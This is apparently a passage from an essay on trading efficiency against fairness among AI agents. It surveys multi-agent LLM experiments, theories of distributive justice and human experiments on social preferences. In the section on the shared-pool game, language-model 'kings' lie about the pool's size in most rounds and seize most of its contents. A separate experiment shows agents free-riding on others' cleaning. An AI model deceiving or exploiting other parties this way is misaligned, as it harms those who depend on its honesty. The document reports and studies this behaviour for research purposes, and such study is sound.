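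An equality score alone is therefore not enough to tell the best result from the worst. It can also discourage the first step out of mutual defection, because when one agent starts to cooperate alone, the total reward for the round rises from 0.8 to 1 but the rewards go from equal to completely unequal.

Changing the size of the penalties had a large effect on some models. Grok cooperated in 27 per cent of its decisions at the smallest penalties and in 91 per cent when the penalties were doubled. The average gap between the two agents showed no trend as the penalties grew. One likely reason is that a pair that moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation becomes richer without becoming more or less equal.

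Some of the inequality probably came from the agents' instructions. The experimenters told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, and gave opposite instructions to the two agents in half the pairs. Qwen cooperated in 7 per cent of decisions when told it was cooperative and in 80 per cent when told it was selfish, so in a pair of Qwen agents with opposite instructions, one would tend to exploit the other. The prompt is a story about a criminal interrogation, so the model may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the interrogators.

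The study can't measure how much total payoff is lost by choosing a fair outcome, because the game satisfies the condition 2R > T + S, so the outcome with the highest total is also an equal one.

### Kings, bosses and a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, examined what happens when one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round an agent can take up to $30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 is left the pool collapses and the game ends. An agent's reward for the round is

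$$\frac{\text{amount taken}}{3} + \frac{\text{amount left in the pool}}{4}$$

Taking a dollar brings an agent 33 cents but reduces each agent's share of the pool by 25 cents, so the taker gains 8 cents and the other three lose 75 cents between them. The agents reach the highest total, 1,440, by taking nothing for all 12 rounds, which gives each of them 360.

Borah compared four versions of the game. In one, all four agents are citizens with equal power. In another, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a king also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the average total reward and the equality index with 2N for six of the models.

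| Model | Citizens: total | Equality | King: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,052 | 0.996 | 953 | 0.960 |
| GPT-5 | 925 | 1.000 | 185 | 0.952 |
| o3 | 929 | 0.995 | 551 | 0.966 |
| o4-mini | 611 | 0.978 | 54 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 920 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,032 | 0.999 | 42 | 0.653 |

The total and equality fell together. Averaged over these six models, the total was 912 with equal citizens, 625 with a boss, 308 with a king and 260 with a king who could lie. In the same order, equality was 0.99, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.79. Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by announcing a smaller pool than the real one.

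Greed often left the king worse off too. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the whole group earned 42, while a single citizen in the equal version earned about 258. With GPT-5, o4-mini and Llama, the group's total under a king was also smaller than one citizen's reward under equal power. Even if these kings had received the entire total, they would have earned more as citizens with equal power, so they did not gain from the lost efficiency.

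GPT-5 scored 0.952 for equality under a king, although the total had fallen by 80 per cent. The agents shared the pool fairly evenly until it collapsed, after about four rounds on average.

Borah's "efficiency" score can also mislead. It compares what agents take from the pool with the most they could take sustainably, so a group that leaves money in the pool loses points. GPT-5's citizens scored a perfect 1.000 and GPT-4o's only 0.809, yet GPT-4o's citizens earned more. They earned 1,052, which was still 27 per cent below the maximum of 1,440, even though equality was almost perfect. Fairness can't explain that shortfall, because earnings are also equal in the outcome that reaches the maximum.

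Borah repeated the king version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the neutral names "Agent A" and "Agent D", and the results barely changed, which suggests that the models weren't just acting out a greedy king from fiction. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the collapses either. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, but as king it took 96 per cent of what remained. Across all eleven models, the larger the share the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86).

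Kings played by Llama and GPT-4o-mini took much more than human kings did. In the laboratory experiment on which Borah based the game, 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. In the first round of the simulation, kings took $17.40 with GPT-4o, $60 with Llama and $72.60 with GPT-4o-mini. The human kings had less incentive to hold back than the simulated ones, because they played only once and had no future rounds to protect.

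The six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model.

### Free-riding, bidding and fairness

Other work suggests that cooperation among separate models is fragile. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in GovSim, an earlier simulation in which groups of language models share a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it. The paper also reports that experiments with public goods show that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

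*OpenSocialJax* (2026) offers the closest comparison with Gallego's experiments, because its agents play a version of Cleanup. Each of the five agents has a language model that makes its decisions and keeps notes between trials. At first the agents actively helped clean. With nearly every model, the cleaning then fell to fewer agents over successive trials while the rest picked apples. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." None of the models fully solved the dilemma.

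The opposite happened with the shared programs, where repeated revision under the maximin goal led to a rota. The separate agents learned from experience that somebody else would clean. They saw only their own apple rewards, so they could easily overlook how much those apples depended on the cleaners.

Separate models did better in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), where agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. In one example, two agents each value the whole resource at 2. The Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its bid alone, is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the resource and earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9, so their total earnings rise from 1 to 1.8 and are still split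 equally.

The agents moved towards such low bids. When one bid 0.1 and the other 0.2, the lower bidder earned 0.57 and the higher bidder 1.13. The lower bidder did not retaliate, reasoning that it was earning more than before and that the other agent might match its bid and equalise their profits. Yao and colleagues concluded from such reasoning that fairness was central to the agents' cooperation.

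They modelled each agent as maximising its own reward, plus an altruism weight times its estimate of the others' rewards, minus a penalty for differences between the agents' bids. The altruism weight fell as the last round approached and dropped almost to zero after another agent broke the implicit agreement.

However, much of the cooperation was due to the prompt, which told the agents that lower bids would benefit everyone, advised them to signal willingness to cooperate, and suggested punishing anyone who took advantage. Agents told to maximise their immediate reward reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents also failed to approach the Pareto frontier when they could see only the sum of the bids and not who had made them.

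The model penalises unequal bids, but equal bids produce equal rewards only if the agents value the resource equally. Suppose one agent values the whole resource at 2 and the other at 1. If both make the same very small bid, they earn about 1 and 0.5, a total of 1.5. Giving everything to the first agent would raise the total to almost 2, so equal bids lose about 25 per cent of the possible total and still leave rewards unequal. Yao and colleagues found that very different agents did not reach the highest total, and that an agent stopped trying to match the others once doing so became too costly.

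### Which setting supports the claim that fairness is cheap?

The shared programs provide the better evidence, because Gallego compared fair programs with programs written to maximise the total in the same game. The Gemini result supports only the claim that, in Cleanup, identical agents under central control can share the work almost equally while losing about 1 per cent of the total, or somewhat more if better programs exist. A company that runs its own fleet of identical robots is in roughly this position. The Sonnet result shows that the company could still lose much more by choosing a poor way to share the work.

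The agents in the experiments with separate models have a different problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared pool and the bidding game with equal valuations, they could reach the highest total with equal rewards, so fairness would not reduce the total, but they lose reward by failing to cooperate. Robots from rival companies would face this problem before they had to choose between equality and a higher total, and a good rota would help them only if each company had a reason to follow it.

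## Which loss of efficiency is worth accepting for fairness?

Whether to accept a 20 per cent loss of total reward depends on why the division of rewards matters. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) assumes that people can be worse off than others in ways that matter morally, and that these differences come in degrees. A reward in reinforcement learning is a number that a designer uses to adjust a policy, so an agent with a low total is not necessarily worse off in Parfit's sense.

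### What an agent's reward stands for

The division may matter because the agents act for people. If one company owns both the good cleaner A and the poor cleaner B, it gets 10 apples from the outcome (0, 10) and 8 from (3, 5), so it only loses from the fairer division. If A and B belong to different people, the choice of outcome also determines how many apples each person gets.

Equal rewards for agents can still mean unequal benefits for people. Suppose ten agents earn 10 each, but one person owns nine of them and another owns the tenth. With the 2N formula, the equality index is 1 for the agents but 0.6 for the owners, who receive 90 and 10.

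People's needs also differ. In an example from Mendez and Kampik, six people apply for subsidies. The two who need 10 get 30, the two who need 20 get 20, and the two who need 30 get 10. If the people who need 10 and those who need 30 swapped subsidies, everyone would have exactly enough, yet the total and the equality index would stay the same.

Unfair terms can also make cooperation break down. Suppose A's owner can withdraw, after which both agents act selfishly and end at (2, 2). The owner will refuse (0, 10) but gains from any schedule that gives A more than 2. A earns exactly 2 when it cleans two thirds of the time. B then earns 6.67, and the total is 13 per cent below the maximum, compared with 25 per cent below for equal earnings. On this reasoning, fairness matters only as a way to keep A's owner from withdrawing, so a designer who can force A to clean doesn't need it.

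The most speculative reason to accept a loss of efficiency for fairness is that the agents themselves might have interests. Even if they do, reward would be a poor measure of how well an agent's life was going. Doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for it, and a trained agent can keep working after the designer has stopped calculating rewards. It is also unclear whether ten copies of one program would count as ten individuals.

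The moral theories are easiest to compare if A and B belong to different people, neither owner deserves more, and each unit of reward would benefit either owner by the same amount. The outcomes to rank are (0, 10), (3, 5), (3.75, 3.75) and (2, 2).

### Utilitarianism

Utilitarians want the largest sum of benefits, so they choose (0, 10). The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known modern argument for this view. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, reconstructs it by imagining someone who has to choose a society without knowing which of its n members they will be. If every position is equally likely, their expected benefit is the average:

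$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$$

Someone equally likely to be either owner would get, on average, 5 from (0, 10), 4 from (3, 5), 3.75 from the equal split and 2 from (2, 2).

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that does not need this thought experiment. If each individual's and society's preferences about risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The equal weights come from the equal chances, and the post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his view that this step requires no "additional ethical postulates".

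The main objection is that B's gain does nothing for A's owner, who knows which agent is theirs. Rawls does not allow larger advantages for people in one position to justify disadvantages for people in another. He connects this with Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replies that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to is not using them as a means. If it were, he adds, sacrificing one person's important need for another's trivial one would be a worse violation. This reply is stronger for unowned apples than for labour. In (0, 10), A does all the cleaning and B's owner gets all the apples, which looks much more like using someone.

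The equal chance is sometimes real, as when a company assigns identical robots to roles at random every morning. Each owner can expect the average outcome and over many days will receive roughly that, so all the owners have a reason to want the highest total.

### Rawls and the worst-off

Rawls also imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own position, but he does not let them assume that every position is equally likely. He argues that they would accept the difference principle, which allows only inequalities that bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. Applied to A and B, it selects (3.75, 3.75).

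This principle is appealing partly because nobody deserves the abilities they were born with. B's owner can't object to a smaller share on the ground that B happened to have the more productive role. The principle still allows any inequality that helps the worst off, so it ranks (4, 9) above the equal split.

Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to absurd choices. Someone in New York choosing between a poor job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. In his medical example, there is enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets it because he or she is worse off.

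Rawls has a good reply to the medical example. He meant his principles for judging the basic institutions of a society by comparing representative positions, such as that of an unskilled worker, and not for dividing goods among particular people we know. He also argues that extreme trade-offs don't arise in a society that already guarantees equal liberties and fair opportunities. Harsanyi answers that the two theories give the same result in most ordinary cases, so we have to compare them in the cases where they differ.

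Both sides of this exchange give reasons not to use maximin for AI agents without further argument. Rawls excluded problems like sharing apples between two known agents. Designers can also create the extreme cases that he thought societies avoid, such as the earlier one in which A could earn almost nothing and maximin wasted 98 per cent of the total. His theory is more relevant to lasting rules for a market in which agents act for millions of people.

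*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that the disagreement is moral rather than a technical question of decision theory. Rawls's model reflects autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's reflects impersonality.

### Equality and levelling down

Maximin favours equality only when equality helps the worst-off. Parfit calls people who believe that inequality is bad in itself "telic egalitarians". Someone who cared only about equality would rank (3.75, 3.75) and (2, 2) joint first, so most egalitarians also value the sum of benefits.

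Parfit's Divided World thought experiment is a strong case for the view that equality matters in itself. Humanity is split into two halves, and neither knows the other exists. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Many people prefer the second version, although its average is lower. Their preference can't come from worry about envy or conflict, since neither could arise between the two halves.

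The levelling-down objection concerns changes that remove inequality without helping anyone. In a change from (3, 5) to (2, 2), both owners lose, but telic egalitarians have to say that the change is good in one way. One of Parfit's examples is blinding the sighted so that everyone is equally blind.

Strong egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think that a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off can sometimes be better overall because it increases equality. Moderates think that the lost benefits always outweigh the gain in equality in such cases. Parfit (2012) argues that the moderate view is still open to objection, because a theory can be implausible about what makes an outcome better in one way even if its overall verdicts are right.

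Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling-down objection. In what Parfit considers Temkin's best example, the worst murderers fare better than the most saintly people. Many would call this bad, even if it were bad for none of the people involved. The example casts doubt on the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone, but it doesn't show that inequality is bad when nobody has done anything wrong. Parfit finds the objection powerful but not decisive.

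The objection matters in practice for machine learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identified cases in which constraints meant to make automated decisions fairer left some groups significantly worse off. A large enough penalty on the gap between agents' rewards can also leave some agents worse off, as in the example of the fast and slow berry pickers.

Zheng and colleagues scored their simulated economy by multiplying the total by the equality index, a method that does not reward levelling down. With four agents and their version of the index, one more coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest agent, 1.33 if it goes to the next poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the second richest, and nothing if it goes to the richest.

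Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only if someone has acted wrongly, a view Parfit calls deontic. If the wind blows more resources to one person, there may be nothing to correct. But Parfit notes that if we could distribute talents, a deontic egalitarian might well call it unfair to distribute them unequally. Designers of multi-agent systems often do this when they set each agent's speed and starting position. The complaint is weaker if an owner chose to buy a slower agent at a lower price, because most egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices.

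### Priority for the worse-off

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, or prioritarianism, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone with little matters a lot whether or not anyone else has more.

In the running example, B gives up 5 for A to gain 3 in the change from (0, 10) to (3, 5), and gives up 1.25 for A to gain 0.75 in the change from (3, 5) to (3.75, 3.75). Both changes waste 40 per cent of what B gives up. A utilitarian rejects both and a follower of maximin accepts both. A prioritarian can accept the first and reject the second, because A's need is less urgent once A has 3.

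Prioritarians can also prefer the equal version of the Divided World, but they find nothing good in (2, 2) compared with (3, 5), since both owners have less. Prioritarianism therefore keeps much of what attracts people to equality while avoiding the levelling-down problem.

One objection to prioritarianism is that it doesn't specify how much priority the worse-off should get. Parfit accepts this and says we have to use our judgement. Another objection, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009, concerns choices that affect only one person. Suppose someone rationally prefers a gamble with equal chances of a benefit of 0 or 10 to a certain benefit of 4. A prioritarian who values each result by its square root would choose the certain 4 for them, because its value is 2, while the gamble's expected value is about 1.58. Overriding the person's own preference seems wrong when nobody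 else is affected. Prioritarians could reply that priority applies only to conflicts between people, but they would then have to explain why a low level of benefit matters more only when someone else is involved.

### Enough for everyone

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected economic equality as a moral ideal and argued that what matters is whether each person has enough. In *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, Chung (2016) describes "enough" as a standard of reasonable contentment that doesn't depend on what others have.

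In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units to share. Dividing the food equally gives everyone four units, and they all die, while giving five units each to eight people can keep those eight alive.

Which of the four outcomes are acceptable depends on the threshold. If 3 is enough, both (3, 5) and (3.75, 3.75) are acceptable. If 4 is enough, (3, 5) satisfies one owner and (3.75, 3.75) satisfies neither, but the equal split has a smaller combined shortfall (0.5 instead of 1). The doctrine therefore has to specify whether to count the people who fall short or add up their shortfalls.

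Its main weakness is that it ignores differences above the threshold. If 2 is enough, it gives no reason to prefer (3, 5) to (2, 2). The usual reply is to add another aim, such as maximising the total once everyone has enough. With that aim and a threshold of 2 or 3, (3, 5) comes first. Choosing a threshold is hard for human lives but can be easier for machines, because a delivery robot either has enough charge to finish its round or doesn't.

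### Nash's product rule

In 1950 John Nash asked how two rational bargainers would divide the gains from an agreement if each had a known fallback. He proved that only one rule satisfies these four conditions, assuming that the bargainers can mix outcomes:

- The outcome is Pareto efficient.
- If the two bargainers are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the units or the zero point of one bargainer's benefits doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
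- Removing outcomes that the rule didn't select doesn't change the selection.

The rule maximises the product of the two gains over the fallback. With a fallback of (0, 0), it is proportional fairness and selects (3, 5). With a fallback of (2, 2), the gains at (3, 5) are 1 and 3, and their product is 3. The gains at (3.75, 3.75) are 1.75 each, and their product is 3.06, so the rule selects the equal split.

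The rule's ethical drawback is that it rewards bargaining power. Suppose B could earn 6 alone while A could earn nothing. If the agents can rotate, the rule gives 1.2 to A and 8 to B. A designer who wants to keep both owners in the group may want this result, because B's owner would leave if B received less than 6. A designer with a different aim can set both fallbacks to zero.

| View | First choice | (2, 2) compared with (3, 5) |
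|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | (0, 10) | Worse |
| Difference principle | (3.75, 3.75) | Worse |
| Equality alone | (3.75, 3.75) and (2, 2) tie | Better |
| Equality and the sum of benefits | Depends on the weights, but never (2, 2) | Better in one way |
| Priority | (0, 10), (3, 5) or (3.75, 3.75), depending on the degree of priority | Worse |
| Sufficiency, with 3 as enough | (3, 5) and (3.75, 3.75) tie | Worse |
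| Nash's product, with a fallback of zero | (3, 5) | Worse |

Only the views that value equality for its own sake find anything good in (2, 2) over (3, 5).

### What choosing alpha commits a designer to

A designer who uses alpha-fairness has to choose a degree of priority, whether or not they think of it in those terms. Under the rule, one more unit for a poorer agent counts as much as this many units for a richer one:

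$$\left(\frac{\text{richer agent's reward}}{\text{poorer agent's reward}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

| Richer agent has | Alpha = 0.5 | Alpha = 1 | Alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten times as much | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

The exchange rate between two agents depends only on the ratio of what they have, so it is the same for agents with 1 and 10 as for agents with 100 and 1,000. Okun was willing to lose 60 per cent of a transfer between families whose incomes differed by a factor of nine, which corresponds to an alpha of a little over 0.4.

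Larger changes show how much stricter the rule becomes. Suppose a new policy would cut a poor agent's reward from 1 to 0.5 and raise a rich agent's reward above its current 10. At alpha = 0.5, the policy is worthwhile if the rich agent's reward exceeds about 11.9. At alpha = 1, the reward must exceed 20. At alpha = 2, no amount is enough, because the poor agent's loss lowers the objective by 1, while even an unlimited reward for the rich agent would raise it by only 0.1.

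Rawls described rules of this kind, which lie between the plain total and maximin, and thought they might at first seem more plausible than his own principle. A utilitarian may favor such a rule because each extra apple brings a smaller benefit the more apples someone has, and a prioritarian because each extra benefit matters less the better off someone is. Parfit points out that the two reasons can combine. If benefits grow with the square root of apples and their moral importance grows with the square root of benefits, importance grows with the fourth root of apples, which corresponds to alpha = 0.75.

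Alpha can also represent an attitude to risk. Someone with an equal chance of being either owner, who values apples by the alpha-fairness formula, will rank outcomes exactly as the rule does. Rawls notes that the more risk-averse this person is, the closer Harsanyi's approach comes to the difference principle.

These justifications require different evidence, such as how much people benefit from extra income or how much risk they accept. Good training results don't support any of them. If one agent has a tenth of another's reward, a designer who lowers alpha from 1.5 to 0.5 to make training more stable also reduces the value of one unit for the poorer agent from about 32 units for the richer agent to about 3.

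### Fair chances or fair results?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theorem gives no weight to fair chances. Suppose two identical agents would receive rewards of either (0, 10) or (10, 0), depending on which one cleans. If society is indifferent between these outcomes, Harsanyi's axioms require it to be indifferent between choosing one outright and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a chance at the higher reward.

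The table adds a third option, taking turns within an episode, and shows scores for all three with alpha = 0.5. The scores for chances apply the formula to expected rewards, and the scores for results apply it to the rewards the agents actually get.

| Arrangement | Expected total | Score for chances | Score for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always cleans | 10 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| A coin toss decides who cleans | 10 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
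| The agents take turns | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that a coin toss has the same outcome as an outright choice. If tossing is better than choosing, someone who dislikes the result should want to toss again, and this could go on forever. Diamond's supporters can answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, so a second toss would add nothing. A utilitarian can also favour the coin if people resent an arbitrary choice, by counting that resentment as a harm.

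Parfit treats a fair lottery as a possible requirement of justice when a good can't be divided. Cleaning can be divided, which weakens the case for a lottery. With the good and poor cleaners, tossing a coin to assign the roles gives expected rewards of (3, 5), but each episode ends at (0, 10) or (6, 0). The designer would give up 20 per cent of the expected total, and one of the owners would still get nothing in each episode.

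The difference between fair chances and fair results matters less if the owners can save apples between episodes, because fair chances then lead to fairly even results over many episodes. But if going without apples in one episode does an owner lasting harm, only a fair result within that episode protects them. Xu and colleagues train on expected returns, which optimizes for fair chances.

### Can anyone compare the rewards?

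The theories also differ in what they require us to know. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of differences (who would gain more from a concert ticket?) from comparisons of levels (who is worse off?). Utilitarians need to compare differences, and followers of maximin need to compare levels. Rawls considers it an advantage of his principle that we only need to identify the least favoured person and what that person would prefer. He measures how well off people are by their share of goods that everyone wants, such as income and opportunities.

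Changing only the way a designer measures A's rewards shows how much depends on this. The table identifies each outcome by its original numbers.

| Change to A's rewards | Highest total | Maximin | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 10) | (3.75, 3.75) | (3, 5) |
| Multiply by 10 | (3.75, 3.75) | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Add 4 | (0, 10) | (3, 5) | (0, 10) |

Adding a constant to one agent's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest total, and multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change which has the highest product. Nash's full rule maximizes the product of the agents' gains over their fallbacks. Neither change affects its choice, because the agent's fallback changes in the same way and its gains keep the same proportions. This makes the rule attractive when nobody knows how one agent's units relate to another's. But it also means that the rule doesn't use such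 comparisons even when we can make them, for instance when one agent's owner is plainly starving.

Harsanyi thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing how much people benefit or suffer from ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. If two people had the same tastes, each could judge the other's benefit by imagining being in their position. Real people differ because of their genes, education and experience, so we estimate how these differences affect them, and we sometimes get it wrong. He admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy a form of abstract art that we don't enjoy.

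This method works for the owners of AI agents, but it doesn't extend easily to the agents. Two agents may behave identically even if one gets a reward of 1 per apple and the other gets 10, so their behaviour can't reveal whether an apple is worth more to one of them. Demir and colleagues' method puts each agent's reward on a scale from its own worst to its own best. The rescaled rewards are comparable only by convention, like marks from two exams that are both scored out of 100 but aren't equally hard. If the agents act for people, a designer can avoid the problem by comparing outcomes for those people, such as minutes of delay or the cost of electricity.

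## What balance do people choose, and who should set it?

Philosophers have defended each of (0, 10), (3, 5) and (3.75, 3.75) as the best outcome for the good and poor cleaners. When economists offer people similar choices with real money, most people care about both the total and the worst-off person's share. How much they care about each varies from person to person and with how the experimenter asks.

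### Dividing money between strangers

For *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the simplest games, one person chose between two sets of payments and nobody else acted. A hundred payment units were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| Who receives the payments | Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose 1 | Chose 2 |
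|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, chooser | (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 31% | 69% |
| Another person, chooser | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 51% | 49% |
| Another person, chooser | (200, 700) | (600, 600) | 27% | 73% |
| Another person, chooser | (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 67% | 33% |
| Two other people | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 46% | 54% |
| Two other people | (400, 400) | (1,200, 0) | 82% | 18% |

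The choosers in the last two rows are closest to a designer's position, because their own payment was the same either way. Equality reduced the two recipients' total by 29 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second, yet support for it rose from 46 to 82 per cent. The difference is how much the worse-off recipient gained from equality, which was 25 units in the first case and 400 in the second. A fixed percentage therefore can't describe the loss people will accept.

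A single alpha can't describe the group either. Under alpha-fairness, preferring (400, 400) to (750, 375) requires an alpha above about 12, which is close to maximin, while preferring (1,200, 0) to (400, 400) requires an alpha below 0.37. Some people made each choice, although these two games had only 24 and 22 participants.

Charness and Rabin conclude that people care more about raising the total, and especially the payments of those who have least, than about narrowing gaps. They compared this theory with inequality aversion in the two-person games where only one person chooses between two options. When only one option fit a theory, people chose it 87 per cent of the time if the theory was concern for the total and the worst-off, and 46 per cent of the time if it was inequality aversion.

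People also reacted to how others had behaved. About half the choosers gave up 25 units to raise the other person's payment from 400 to 750. When the other person had first turned down equal payments of 550 each, only 7 per cent of choosers made this sacrifice in one session and 18 per cent in another. Alpha-fairness depends only on the final rewards, so it would treat these cases alike.

### Is it inequality or poverty that people dislike?

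An equal division usually also helps the worst-off, so a person who picks it may care about equality or about the worst-off. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) separates the two motives. Students in Berlin each chose one of three ways to pay a group of three. In the games below, the chooser's own payment, the middle number in each bracket, was the same in all three options. Payments are in German marks, and 30 students played each game.

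| What a lower total does | Highest total | Middle option | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the worst-off | (21, 12, 3): 40% | (17, 12, 4): 17% | (13, 12, 5): 43% |
| Helps the worst-off, and the chooser is richest | (11, 12, 2): 27% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (5, 12, 4): 53% |
| Narrows gaps but leaves the lowest payment at 4 | (14, 4, 5): 60% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (8, 4, 7): 33% |
| Makes both other people poorer | (16, 8, 5): 70% | (13, 8, 3): 27% | (10, 8, 1): 3% |

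In the first three rows, the lowest total is 16 to 17 per cent below the highest. About half the students accepted the lower total when it helped the worst-off, and a third accepted it when it only narrowed gaps.

Many students seem to have followed a rule without considering how much it reduced the total. In another game, helping the worst-off reduced the total by only 4 per cent, but 37 per cent of students chose to do it, slightly fewer than the 43 per cent who did so in the first row, where it reduced the total by 17 per cent.

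Engelmann and Strobel also fitted a statistical model to the pooled choices. One more mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.5, while one more mark in the total multiplied them by 1.1 to 1.2. Fehr and Schmidt's form of inequality aversion added almost nothing, and looked important only when the model left out the worst-off person's payment.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) argued in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that this result depended on the choice of participants, who were students of economics and business. In a later version, Fehr and colleagues wrote that the participants' background partly explained the result, because such students choose their subject and learn in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. They found a much weaker preference for efficiency among non-economists.

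The objection limits how far the Berlin percentages apply to the general public. Teaching probably explains less of the result than self-selection, since Engelmann and Strobel ran their sessions in the first weeks of introductory courses. The objection also concerns how much weight people give the total, and they may still care strongly about the worst-off.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

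Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people vote on rules that affect how much there is to share, whereas people in the experiments above chose between payments that somebody else had fixed. Four players receive coins in every round. One always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it.

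Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of its 10 coins and the three poor players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. A strict egalitarian rule pays everyone 4.4. A libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others get about 5 each.

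The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort and ignores initial luck, but the rich player gets back only half of what it contributes. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, so trying to correct inequality reduced the total.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players, including how they voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

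| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57% |
| People who had practised dividing the fund | 62% |

The learned rule's closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule. It got 64.5 per cent of the votes when all players started with equal amounts, but 47.4 per cent when the starting amounts were most unequal, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

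In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a follow-up method that starts from random rules and needs no rivals designed by researchers. After about seven rounds of human voting and retraining, it also produced a rule that beat strong human-designed ones. This supports the method, though only in the same game. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their votes will train a rule may vote strategically to influence it.

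### Choosing a principle before knowing one's place

Voters in that game knew whether they were rich or poor. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what changes when people don't know this, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Across five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees, with some members in much richer fields than others. The other three members were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people.

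Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best fields. Participants chose either before they learned their own position or with full knowledge of it.

The veil made people more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged in four of the five studies. The two largest, with about 890 participants each, gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into 72 per cent support. A smaller study gave 9.3, but its margin of error ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The effect persisted when participants knew that the other players were programs.

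The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, where Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed participants charts of the outcomes. That study had 235 participants, about as many as two of the studies that did find an effect, so sample size alone doesn't explain the difference well. The words "most disadvantaged" in the descriptions may have contributed to the effect in the other studies.

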